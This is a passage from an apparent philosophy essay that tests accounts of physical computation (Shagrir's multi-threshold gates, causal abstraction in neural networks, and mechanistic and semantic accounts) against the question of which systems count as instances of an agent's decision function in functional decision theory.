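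Shagrir describes a component with two inputs and one output that works with three voltage levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). It emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. If an engineer counts high voltages as 1 and all others as 0, the component is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If she counts middle voltages as 1 too, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

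| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 (AND) | Middle and high count as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In both of these mappings, each group of voltages is a single continuous range, the engineer can choose the labels before she switches the component on, and the component would follow either table for every pair of inputs. Putnam's mapping has none of these features. Shagrir concludes that the component satisfies Chalmers's conditions for both gates.

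The ambiguity remains in a larger circuit, even though the engineer has to use the same threshold throughout. A chain of four such components is either all AND gates or all OR gates. Shagrir then adds another component, which emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a middle voltage otherwise. It is an AND gate at either threshold. If the engineer alternates the two components, starting with the new one, the chain computes AND-AND-AND-AND at the high threshold and AND-OR-AND-OR at the low one.

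Shagrir thinks that one could build two automata of any complexity into the same machine in this way, though he has no mathematical proof. One of his examples fails. It is a three-level component that is supposed to be an XOR gate (1 if exactly one input is 1) at the high threshold and a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) at the low one. No such component is possible, because given a middle and a high input, it would have to emit a high voltage to be an XOR gate and a low voltage to be a NAND gate. Four levels solve the problem, because they can stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. One way of grouping the levels then gives the first digit and another gives the second, so the engineer can combine any two gates. But this machine is much like an ordinary computer that runs two programs side by side.

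Shagrir agrees that Chalmers's account prevents a rock from implementing the automaton of a human mind, but argues that it doesn't prevent one machine from implementing two equally complex automata. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, such a machine could have two minds, one of which sees a red ball where the other sees a blue one. Chalmers is not very troubled by this, since a powerful future computer might run two AI programs that both have minds. Shagrir finds it harder to accept, partly because the additional mind would be deluded and would have no effects of its own.

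The same component can simulate two agents who disagree about Newcomb's problem. Suppose one input is 1 if the predictor is right 99% of the time and 0 if she is right half the time. The other is 1 if the prize in box B is $1,000,000 and 0 if it is $500. FDT recommends one-boxing only if both inputs are 1. With a good predictor and a $500 prize, for example, one-boxing is worth $495 and two-boxing $1,005. If 1 stands for one-boxing, FDT's advice in these four situations matches the output of an AND gate. The choices of a rasher agent, who takes one box if either input is 1, match the output of an OR gate. When one input is high and the other low, the component outputs a middle voltage, which counts as two-boxing for the FDT agent and as one-boxing for the rash one.

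The FDT agent has a better reason to include this component in her hypotheticals than the rock, because it would have responded to other situations as she would. But she may not know what to suppose about it. If both inputs are high and she supposes that her function outputs two-boxing, the component would emit less than 5 volts, but the voltage could be low or middle, since both count as 0. This doesn't matter if the predictor's machine fills box B only when the component emits more than 5 volts, because the box is then empty in either case. But if the machine fills the box at anything over 2.5 volts, she can't tell whether two-boxing would get her $1,000 or $1,001,000. In that case, the predictor has built a machine that acts on the rash agent's choice. The FDT agent can't find this out from the component alone and has to look at what it is connected to.

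### Decodings chosen in advance

In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, David Wolpert and Jan Korbel give a more general argument. They consider a physical system that can run any program. It starts in a state that encodes a program and some data, and later reaches a state that encodes the program's output. If we keep only the starting states that encode one program, such as addition, and label each with its data alone, then the system adds under this decoding. It multiplies under a decoding based on a multiplication program, and there are infinitely many programs to choose from.

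For any single run, this proves less than Shagrir's component does. The decodings for addition and multiplication use different starting states, so if the system starts in a state that encodes the addition program and two numbers, the multiplication decoding has no label for that state. Similarly, a laptop can run any program without running all of them at once. Wolpert and Korbel also hold that many systems fit several computations even if they can't run every program, but they cite earlier work for this.

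Wolpert and Korbel distinguish constructed computers, whose designers choose a decoding before the machine runs, from systems such as brains and insect colonies, where someone has to infer or impose one. The machine that runs the predictor's simulation is a constructed computer and the agent's brain is not, so an FDT agent may find it easier to say what the predictor's machine computes than what she computes herself. No designer chose a decoding for MacAskill's economy either, and Wolpert and Korbel list modern economies among the systems that people have interpreted as computers.

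They admit that it may be ill-posed to ask which of these computations is "the" computation a system performs. Their framework identifies all the computations that fit the system. But an FDT agent needs a single one, because its formula has a variable for the output of one function.

### Any algorithm for the same task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that people can agree on how to read a system's inputs and outputs, and hence on which function it computes, without settling which algorithm it uses. They study neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. At each layer, the network's state is a list of numbers called activations.

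They start from the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm is a set of variables that affect one another, and the question is whether parts of the network play the same causal roles as those variables. In one of their tasks, which comes from psychology, the network is given two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

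To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher guesses which part of a layer carries the result for the first pair. She runs the network on an input whose first pair matches and saves the activations in that part. Then she runs it on an input in which neither pair matches, so that the right answer is "yes", and during the run she replaces the activations in that part with the saved ones. If she guessed correctly, the network should now answer "no", as if the first pair matched and the second did not.

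Trained networks rarely keep a variable in a separate set of neurons, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate the result back. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, bases an account of implementation on this procedure. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if translating the system in some admissible way and then grouping its variables reproduces the algorithm's causal structure. For one network trained on the task with the two pairs, rotating the activations was a sufficient translation. Combinatorial-state automata also fit easily into this framework.

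Sutter and colleagues prove that if one admits every reversible translation, a network implements every algorithm for its task, as long as five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with sentences.
2. Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
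4. The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, giving the correct output for every input.

No layer loses information, so the researcher can work out the input from the activations at any layer, and from the input the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. The translation encodes all of this information in every coordinate. This is possible because a coordinate is a real number, with infinitely many digits, and it only has to encode countably many states. The researcher can then read any variable off any coordinate.

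Swapping a coordinate usually creates a combination that no input would have produced. The network's ordinary operation doesn't determine which activations such a combination should translate back into, so the proof maps it to activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that these activations exist.

Chalmers could dismiss a similar loophole in his own account because the records it needed would grow exponentially, whereas a real number can hold a record of any length. Actual computers store only finitely many digits, though, so the theorem is about idealized networks. Aaronson's complaint about the waterfall also applies, because whoever constructs the translation must already know how the algorithm responds to every swap. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

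### Networks that cannot do the task

A proof that translations exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them from data. They scored each translation by how often the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. They compared a translation that left the activations unchanged, linear translations such as rotations, and non-linear translations computed by a second neural network.

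On the task with the two pairs, they used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which was right more than 99% of the time after training. Linear translations for the obvious algorithm did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but non-linear translations were nearly perfect in every layer. An algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in the next step scored about 50% with either kind of translation. They suspect that the second network was too small to find the right translation, since it could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on 1.28 million. The theorem does not strictly cover these networks, because their possible inputs are lists of real numbers, which are uncountable.

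Another experiment bears more directly on what it means to use the same algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to evaluate a logical formula as "(p and q) or (q and r)" and another to evaluate it by a shorter, equivalent method, "q and (p or r)". In the layer where they had trained the method in, linear translations scored perfectly for the method each network had learned. For the other method, they scored about 75% on the network trained on the long method and about 65% on the network trained on the short one. Non-linear translations scored almost perfectly for both methods on both networks, so this test could no longer distinguish the networks, even though the researchers knew which method each had learned.

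The most surprising results came from untrained networks, whose weights were random. On the task with the two pairs, non-linear translations scored over 80% on such a network. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. Even after full training, only the two larger models could do this. But non-linear translations scored 100% on untrained models of every size for an algorithm that works out the recipient from the order of the names.

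A network can score highly on swaps while failing the task, even though the proof's fifth condition is that the network solve the task. The proof needs that condition for runs without a swap, where translating the activations and translating them back cancel out, so the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. In a run with a swap, the researcher puts new activations into the network, and a powerful translation can produce ones that lead to the correct output. In the experiments with the two pairs, every run that counted towards the score included a swap, and Sutter and colleagues measured the network's ordinary accuracy separately.

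Such a network does not implement the algorithm by the paper's own definition, because an implementation must also give the algorithm's output when nobody interferes. Swapping in activations saved from the same input would reveal this, since the swap would change nothing and the network would give its usual wrong answer. The random networks show that a high score is weak evidence of implementation when the translation is powerful, but they do not extend the theorem to systems that behave differently from the algorithm.

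The perfect score on the largest untrained language model also depended on familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested that model on names absent from the translation's training data, they found no translation that worked. On the trained model, non-linear translations remained perfect with unfamiliar names, and linear ones still did fairly well.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that any network that meets the conditions implements, in their permissive sense, every algorithm for the task. They show how odd this can be with a small circuit for the task with the two pairs. One part of the circuit decides whether the first pair matches. Another computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and no part decides whether the second pair matches. But the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the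 second. Under a translation that computes the second result from the other two, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm.

Intervening on the translated circuit is awkward. To make it behave as if the first pair matched, one must fix the first part at "match" and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. Still, the translation correctly predicts the effect of every such intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that causal explanation is about control and about answering "what if things had been different?" questions, and by that standard they find nothing wrong with the translation.

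They put the missing constraint in explanation instead. A claim about implementation can be true and still explain very little, because people rarely want to understand one fixed system on a fixed list of inputs. They want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child uses the obvious algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, she should also manage pairs of arrows, once she can tell up from down. A contrived translation supports no such prediction. The failure with unfamiliar names fits this view well. (Geiger, Harding and Icard also report that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the translations, but this is true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first object.)

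On this view, how much to restrict the translations depends on the kind of system and on what one wants to explain. People with different interests could therefore draw different graphs for the same agent, which may seem too loose for a theory of rational choice. But an FDT agent's interest is fairly definite. She wants to know whether the predictor's simulation will match her on her present decision. That decision may be a new input for the simulation, so a translation that worked only for past inputs would be useless to her.

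### Function or algorithm

The theorem's implications for FDT depend on whether a system must share the agent's function, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, or her algorithm, as Soares and Levinstein usually put it. If sharing her function is enough, the theorem adds no instances, because it applies only to networks that already give her output for every input. Sutter and colleagues also keep the interpretation of inputs and outputs fixed, so relabelling prices as choices cannot make the economy an instance.

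The theorem matters more if a system has to share her algorithm. Suppose one agent calculates expected utilities, another follows a long list of rules, and both make the same choice in every possible problem. If the second agent's brain is a network that meets the five conditions, it also implements the first agent's algorithm. So if translations are unrestricted, requiring the same algorithm rules out almost no systems that behave the same way. It might still rule out a bare lookup table, which goes from input to output in one step and so has no intermediate states to correspond to the algorithm's intermediate variables.

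Someone who still wants to require the same algorithm could admit only linear translations, which distinguished the two networks trained on the logical formula. But that requirement would be a bad policy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two agents who always choose alike play each other, and each treats the other as independent because their algorithms differ. Each then defects, although both would have done better by cooperating. Neither could have defected alone, since they give the same output on every input. This is a reason to base FDT on functions rather than algorithms, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

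Sharing a function exactly is also a demanding requirement, which near copies don't meet. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that follows an algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it makes a mistake. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm that has the mistake built in. They suggest that the original algorithm might still explain the network better, for example if the larger system treats the odd output as an error and tends to correct it. A predictor who is right 99% of the time may be running a simulation like this. The simulation's inputs and outputs alone don't determine whether it computes the agent's function and sometimes malfunctions, or computes a slightly different function perfectly.

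## Mechanistic accounts of computation

If somebody built a simulation to reproduce the agent's choices, and it gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, those answers are mistakes. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, based an account of computation on purposes of this kind, and developed it further in a 2015 book. He starts from what computer scientists take for granted: calculators compute and hurricanes don't, there is a fact about which computation a machine performs, and machines sometimes get their computations wrong. Putnam and Searle concluded that computational descriptions are trivial, which Piccinini considers absurd and takes as a refutation of their assumptions about what computing is.

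### Mechanisms with a purpose

A mechanism, in Piccinini's sense, is a system of organised parts whose functions explain what the whole system can do. A function here is what a thing is for, not a mathematical function. The heart's function is to pump blood and a refrigerator's is to keep things cool. Both also make noise, but that is not their function. A thing malfunctions when it fails to perform its function. Philosophers call these functions teleological, but "purpose" is less confusing when decision functions are also being discussed.

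A computing mechanism is one whose purpose is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly from its own internal states, by a rule that covers every string of the relevant kind. A string is a series of digits, and a digit is a physical state of one of finitely many types, such as a voltage close to 0 or close to 5 volts. The mechanism's parts must respond the same way to voltages of the same type and be able to respond differently to voltages of different types. A voltage halfway between 0 and 5 volts isn't a digit. A memory cell passes through such voltages whenever it switches from one digit to the other, but in a well-timed machine they don't affect the other parts.

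In his book, Piccinini used the broader notion of a medium-independent vehicle. Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation* quotes his definition of a physical computation as a functional mechanism's manipulation of such a vehicle "according to a rule". A vehicle is whatever the mechanism processes. It is medium-independent if the rule depends only on differences between portions of the vehicle, not on what they are made of. People can add with voltages, gears or beads, because the rule for addition depends only on which numeral stands where. The digestive system is also a mechanism, but it treats fats and proteins differently because of their chemistry. It also mashes successive bites together, which destroys any order that could make them a string. Piccinini therefore doubts that digestion is a computation, though he leaves the question to the science of digestion.

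A mechanism miscomputes if it is computing a function f on an input i and gives an output other than f(i). Many accounts of implementation have trouble explaining this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal account implies that a computer programmed to compute f that malfunctions and produces something else has computed some other function g. A mechanist can say that the computer was computing f and gave the wrong output.

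On this view, the predictor's unreliable simulation is an instance of the agent that occasionally miscomputes, but this classification makes no difference to her choice. Suppose the simulation matches her with probability p, whatever she chooses. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. She should take one box if p is above 0.5005, whether the mismatches come from a worn-out circuit or from a rule that differs slightly from hers.

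### Rocks, cameras and economies

A rock has no parts with purposes, so it isn't a mechanism. Using it as a paperweight gives it a purpose, but not the purpose of turning strings into other strings. Searle's wall, which is there to hold up a roof, doesn't have that purpose either. Piccinini also doesn't count a system's initial states as inputs, because they don't enter the system and later leave it. This excludes Aaronson's waterfall, whose supposed inputs were its initial states.

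The security camera that records the predictor's announcement is a harder case because it does have a purpose, to copy what it picks up. Calling one of its recordings ONE-BOX doesn't give the camera a new computation, since Piccinini regards different labels for the same digits as notational variants. But an agent who hears only "99%" or "50%", and gives a different answer to each, also turns two digits into two digits, so by the same reasoning the camera's computation seems to be a notational variant of hers.

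If her choice also depends on the size of the prize, the camera no longer matches her. She then takes one box in only one of four possible situations, while the camera makes a different recording in each. To match her, three of these recordings would have to count as digits of the same type, but the camera plays them back differently.

A national economy contains many computing mechanisms, such as the computers that match stock exchange orders. The economy as a whole is more like digestion than a calculator, because it matters whether a lorry carries bread or cement. Prices are better candidates than goods for medium-independent vehicles. But even if some market has the purpose of turning bids into prices by a rule, it is an instance of the agent only if that rule is a notational variant of her decision function. MacAskill's example would then require two rules to match across a whole range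 of inputs, not just two processes to resemble each other. Piccinini's account allows this, since two mechanisms can share a rule without sharing an origin.

### What the robust mapping account adds

Piccinini and Neal Anderson later tried to distinguish computing systems from others on purely physical grounds. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises the result, which they published as a book in 2024. Their robust mapping account has three conditions. The system must have physical states for all the states of the computation. The transitions between these states must be lawful and must match the computation's transitions. And each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. They call this condition physical-computational equivalence.

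The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates equivalence with a rock that warms in the sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3, and an automaton that alternates between states 0 and 1. One can map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1. But from the temperature T+2 one can infer that the automaton is in state 0 for the second time, which one can't infer from the state 0 alone. The rock does not implement the automaton because its temperature carries more information than the automaton's state.

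The same reasoning excludes the mapping h, which made the rock outside the agent's window an instance of the ditherer by pairing two different regions with A. It doesn't exclude f, which made the rock a one-boxer, because she goes through each state of her deliberation only once, so A is as informative as r1. Instead, f fails because it provides no physical states for the parts of her table that she never reaches. Chalmers's clock and dial supply those states but violate equivalence. In the rock with a mark, the label B covers two physical states, one with the mark in position 1 and one in position 2, and the position reveals whether the computation started in A or in D. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction modelled on Chalmers's because it violates equivalence, although it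 meets their other conditions.

Equivalence can also exclude systems that an FDT agent wants to include. Suppose that a calculator's display glows slightly brighter whenever an addition involved carrying. Someone who sees a bright 7336 can then infer that the sum was not 7000 + 336, which they couldn't infer from the number alone. If brightness is part of the output state, the calculator violates equivalence, even though the number it displays depends on the sum as much as before. Anderson and Piccinini could map only the shapes of the numerals and ignore their brightness, but they would then need a rule about which physical differences a mapping may ignore. Otherwise, someone could make the warming rock satisfy equivalence by ignoring everything except whether its temperature is an even number of degrees above T.

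The robust mapping account doesn't mention purposes, and Kersten wonders whether it makes the mechanistic account obsolete. Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, finds the requirement of medium independence redundant and is now less optimistic about the role of mechanisms, which he had previously defended. Anderson and Piccinini reply, in effect, that the two accounts are compatible, since a mechanist can add the robust mapping conditions to her own.

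### AND or OR

Shagrir's three-level component can be read as an AND gate or an OR gate, and mechanists disagree about whether the mechanism alone determines which it is. Their answers lead to different counts of an agent's instances.

According to Piccinini, one should group voltages by how a mechanism's parts respond to them. Shagrir's component emits a low voltage if both inputs are low and a middle voltage if one is low and the other is middle. Because it responds differently to low and middle voltages, it seems to have three types of digit and to compute a single three-valued function rather than AND or OR. Equivalence seems to support this. If the component is an AND gate, low and middle outputs both count as 0, but only a low output shows that both inputs were 0. If it is an OR gate, middle and high outputs both count as 1, but only a high output shows that both inputs were 1. This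 fits Anderson and Piccinini's claim that physical computation is determinate.

However, the three-valued answer gives an FDT agent the wrong count of the systems that compute her decision function. She takes one box if both inputs are favourable, whereas the rash agent takes one box if either is. Neither has a third option, so neither computes the three-valued function. But if the predictor's machine fills box B only when the component emits more than 5 volts, the prediction matches the FDT agent's choice in every situation, so she needs to include it in her hypotheticals.

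A mechanist can avoid this by considering the machine around the component. Piccinini says that whether something is a memory register depends on what it contributes to the mechanism that contains it. Similarly, Ma and Kanai say that an engineering context sets the threshold between a transistor's high and low voltages, and that the device itself determines everything after that. The threshold at which the next part responds then determines whether the machine contains an instance of the FDT agent or of the rash one. This gives the right count of instances, but it means that two physically identical components can compute different functions. Some philosophers go further and hold that the machine's wider environment, or what its states represent, must determine which function is computed.

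A different ambiguity arises even with only two voltages. A gate that emits a high voltage only if both inputs are high is an AND gate if high stands for 1, and an OR gate if high stands for 0. Some mechanists therefore think that AND and OR are the same computation in two notations. An engineer can accept this, but it makes an FDT agent count too many instances. Suppose that one predictor uses high voltages to mean a good predictor, a large prize and one-boxing, while another predictor uses low voltages for all three. The first predictor's gate predicts one-boxing only if both inputs are favourable, which is when the FDT agent would one-box. The second's predicts it if either input is favourable, which is when the rash agent would. The gates are the same mechanism, but only the first always matches the FDT agent. To tell them apart, she has to know what the inputs carry information about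 and what the outputs cause.

### Twins, simulations and people who predict

The agent's twin counts as an instance if human brains are computing mechanisms, which Piccinini treats as an empirical question. Anderson and Piccinini argue that cognition involves computation in their sense, but leave it to neuroscientists to find its physical signature. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley objects that the account counts too many things as computing on one reading of "medium-independent" and excludes neural computation on the other. If the second reading is right, neither twin computes anything, but they would still choose alike, and each would still be $999,000 richer if both cooperated than if both defected.

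A computer built to simulate the agent clearly has the purpose that mechanistic accounts require, and medium independence allows silicon to compute the same function as nerve cells. But the two compute the same function only if the agent herself computes, and a computer can simulate something that doesn't compute, such as a river. If brains are like rivers in this respect, the predictor's computer and the agent don't compute the same function, even though the prediction would still track her choice.

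Whether a human predictor who merely thinks about the agent qualifies depends on how she thinks. If she works through the problem as the agent would, with the agent's beliefs and goals in place of her own, then some process in her brain arguably has the purpose of producing the agent's answers, and it would produce different ones for different problems. If she instead remembers that the agent has taken one box in every similar case and predicts the same again, the process follows a different rule, so it is not an instance. But the agent's decision function produced the record she relies on, and the record would have been different if the function had favoured two-boxing. For such a prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on their claim that an accurate representation of a decision function is enough for dependence.

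### The accidental duplicate and the jammed machine

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and some of its molecules happen to form an exact physical copy of the agent. (Donald Davidson published a thought experiment like this in 1987.) Guards put the copy in the other cell of the prisoner's dilemma. It seems to remember her life, it weighs the same considerations, and it will press whichever button she presses. Does it compute her decision function?

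Many philosophers hold that purposes come from history, so that the heart is for pumping because natural selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped. The copy has no ancestors. In *Putting History Back into Mechanisms*, Garson accepts that the heart of such a double would pump blood but would have no mechanism for pumping. By the same reasoning, the copy's brain isn't a mechanism for deciding, and on Piccinini's definition it computes nothing.

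If the agent treats only things that compute her function as varying with her decision, she holds the copy's choice fixed and defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The agent also can't tell by introspection whether she is the original. If she is the copy, she has no decision function, so FDT yields no recommendation for her.

Piccinini avoids most of this with a different account of purposes. *Teleological Functions* describes them as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, such as survival, and counts it as an advantage that a trait can have a purpose without a history of selection. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini argue that when a bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, the gene immediately has the function of protecting its new owner, however the owner acquired it. They say the same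 of accidentally made artefacts, provided that these regularly serve their users' goals. On this account, the copy's heart is for pumping from its first beat. Its brain is presumably for deciding, so it computes what the agent's brain computes.

Even so, the copy's status depends on facts that are irrelevant to the dilemma. In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Maley and Piccinini restrict the relevant goals to those of organisms that belong to a biological population. The copy has no parents, so it belongs to the human population only if membership doesn't require descent. Dong and Piccinini also suggest that a contribution is regular enough if natural selection could act on it, but Fabian Hundertmark replies in the comments that the account then still relies on selection. Suppose that the copy forms on a lifeless planet and survives for one minute, long enough to choose. It belongs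 to no population there, and its brain contributes nothing regular to its survival. It still chooses as the agent does, so her decision to cooperate with it shouldn't depend on whether it could have reproduced.

The robust mapping account gives the right answer without this inquiry because it applies to physical states and their transitions, which the copy shares with the agent. Some mechanists reach the same answer by holding that a mechanism's function depends on what investigators want to explain, so that physically identical machines compute the same thing regardless of their histories.

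A machine can also have the right purpose while its output is independent of the agent's decision. Suppose the predictor's computer jams and outputs ONE-BOX whatever the input. Its purpose is still to compute the agent's decision function, and by Piccinini's definition a mechanism that miscomputes a function is still computing it. The bridge principle then implies that the prediction depends on her decision. But the box is full whatever she does, so if she knows about the fault, she should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

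A mechanist could reply that a jammed machine has stopped computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia allows this, since it describes a malfunctioning machine as failing to compute, or at least failing to finish correctly. But the mechanist would then have to say how badly a machine can malfunction before it stops being an instance of the computation. For an FDT agent, it stops when its output no longer varies with the output of the agent's function, whatever the machine is for. People build predictors to respond to the differences that matter, and natural selection has shaped brains to do so too, so purpose is a useful guide to whether a prediction depends on the agent, though it doesn't create that dependence.

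## Semantic accounts of computation

Besides having a purpose, the predictor's machine differs from a rock in that some of its states are about the agent. According to semantic accounts of computation, a physical process computes only if its states represent something, and what they represent helps to determine which computation it is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor is known for the slogan "no computation without representation". Mathematical functions describe the motions of the planets, but Fodor denied that the solar system computes, presumably because the solar system, unlike an adding machine, contains no representations. He nevertheless thought that only the form of a system's symbols determines which computation it performs. Shagrir holds that their content also matters. Sprevak argues in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010) that every computation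 has to involve content, though the content may be of any type.

A state with content refers to something, and Shagrir thinks that such states in computing systems can also misrepresent things. If someone sees a horse in poor light and thinks "cow", her thought is still about cows, but it misrepresents the horse.

The rock outside the agent's window represents nothing, so on a semantic account it computes nothing. A critic can't change this by declaring that the region r4 stands for taking one box. The critic picked the mapping f to fit what the agent does, and would have picked g if the agent had taken both boxes. Since r4 could not have misrepresented the agent's choice, it doesn't represent that choice. Two people could agree beforehand that the rock being warm at noon will stand for the agent taking one box. The rock would then represent the agent's choice, and might well misrepresent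 it, but it still wouldn't compute the agent's decision function. Shagrir treats content as necessary but not sufficient for computing. He allows that people who assigned numbers to the states of a stomach could perhaps use it to solve certain equations, but only if it also met the other conditions.

Shagrir also separates computing from implementing. In his view, a rock implements some simple automaton whether or not its states have content, but it doesn't compute anything by doing so. This gives a defender of FDT a new reply, since Yudkowsky and Soares write of systems "computing the same function". She can concede that the rock implements the agent's automaton and still deny that the rock's behaviour depends on the agent.

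### Shagrir's argument for content

Shagrir first published his main argument in 2001, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*. It starts from his three-level component, which is an AND gate at the high threshold and an OR gate at the low one. In his book, he pairs it with another component, which is an XOR gate at the high threshold and an OR gate at the low one. At the high threshold, the pair adds two binary digits. The XOR gate gives the last digit of the sum and the AND gate gives the digit to carry, so for 1 + 1 they give 0 and 1, which is 10 in binary. At the low threshold, the same machine is two OR gates.

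Shagrir argues from such cases as follows:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. Something besides implementation must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, what the system's states represent.

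He concludes that content helps to determine what a system computes. To support premise 2, he imagines one person adding with this machine and another adding with a machine that can't be read as a pair of OR gates. We would say the two machines are doing the same computation. If the first person then used her machine for a task that needs the OR gates, we would no longer say this, although nothing inside the machine had changed.

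For premise 4, he points out that the machine's voltages are the same in every context, so they can't select the automaton by themselves, but content can. The component is an AND gate if low and middle voltages both stand for zero and high ones stand for one, and an OR gate if only low voltages stand for zero. Not every change of content changes the computation, though. A sensor whose outputs stand for apples and oranges computes the same thing as one whose outputs stand for green and red, provided that both group the same voltages together.

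This shows that content could do the selecting. Whether anything else could is the main point of dispute.

### Computation without content

Dewhurst, in *Individuation Without Representation*, argues that one can tell a mechanism's digits apart without asking what they represent. On his view, the three-level component computes neither AND nor OR, because what it computes depends on how it processes three types of digit. Shagrir replies that this makes machines differ computationally too easily. If a component turned out to respond differently to 1 volt and 2 volts, it would no longer compute the same thing as its neighbours, even if everyone kept using it as before. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. If so, an FDT agent would have no instances except herself.

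Piccinini accepts that something outside a component helps determine what it computes, but he denies that this has to be content. It may be enough to know how the component interacts with a keyboard and a display, or with sense organs and muscles. If high voltages move an arm and the others don't, the component is an AND gate. Shagrir answers that we can also group the arm's movements in more than one way. Suppose high voltages cause a large movement, middle voltages a medium one and low voltages none. If only large movements count, the component is an AND gate, and if medium ones count too, it is an OR gate. Considering what the arm reaches may only raise the same problem again.

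Shagrir adds a case in which grouping voltages by what they represent gives a different gate than grouping them by their effects. Middle and high voltages both represent oranges and low ones represent apples, but the arm moves only when the voltage is high. We need the OR gate to explain how the system tells oranges from apples, while the AND gate explains when the arm moves. Shagrir thinks that scientists who offer computational explanations often want to explain tasks like telling fruit apart, so he takes content rather than effects to determine what the system computes.

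An FDT agent should classify the predictor's component by its effects rather than its content. Suppose that the component reports its predictions on a screen, where middle and high voltages both mean "she will take one box", but that the machine fills box B only when the voltage is high. Judged by content, the component is an OR gate and computes the rash agent's function, but the money in box B follows the FDT agent's function. She wants to know what is in the box, so she should include the component in her hypotheticals as an AND gate. She can also answer the worry about grouping effects, because her goals determine which differences matter to her. If middle voltages put half a million in the box, she would need to consider three outcomes instead of two.

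The philosopher Frances Egan also emphasizes causes. She holds that a computing system's states and their causal organization are real, whereas descriptions of what the states represent are a "gloss" that we add. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, challenges her with a gate that receives signals from the left and right sides of a robot's gripping surface. In one arrangement, high voltages stand for pressure and the arm moves if either side touches something. In another, low voltages stand for pressure and the arm moves only if both sides do. We explain the movement by OR in the first case and by AND in the second, even though the gate is the same, and Shagrir thinks the difference lies in what the voltages represent.

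Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. How the gate reacts to a given voltage depends on its internal organization, and which voltages reach it depends on how the sensors affect it. These facts may support a description in terms of content, but the content adds nothing to the explanation. An FDT agent can agree, at least about predictors, because she can tell what a predictor's machine computes by tracing what sets its voltages and how they affect the box.

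Michael Rescorla thinks that content matters to some computations but not to others. His example of a computation without content, as Shagrir reports it, is a vending machine that takes coins of 5 and 10 cents and has three internal states. The machine doesn't need to represent anything to follow its table, though we could say that one of its states "represents" that the customer owes another five cents. Shagrir agrees that the machine follows its table but denies that it computes. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2016) holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, which requires the system to move reliably between states as the model's instructions prescribe. Some models may mention only coins and states, while others may mention numbers. His *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013)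 argues from examples in computer science that implementation sometimes requires semantic properties that go beyond causal organization.

Numerals show how that could be. Suppose an ordinary calculator is used by people who count in sixteens. For them, 6288 plus 1048 is 72D0, where D is the digit for thirteen. The calculator still displays 7336, so it doesn't add the numbers they mean. An instruction to add two numbers therefore describes the calculator accurately among people who count in tens but not among people who count in sixteens, though its circuits do the same thing in both places.

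### What the minus sign means

The same approach settles the case of MacAskill's calculators, which compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing in both countries and the same function if it means opposite things. MacAskill calls the choice between these interpretations arbitrary, but it isn't up to observers. Shagrir points out that a laptop's content can come from its designers and users instead. The sign's meaning is then a fact about the people who make and use the foreign calculator, much as it is a fact that "chat" means a cat in French.

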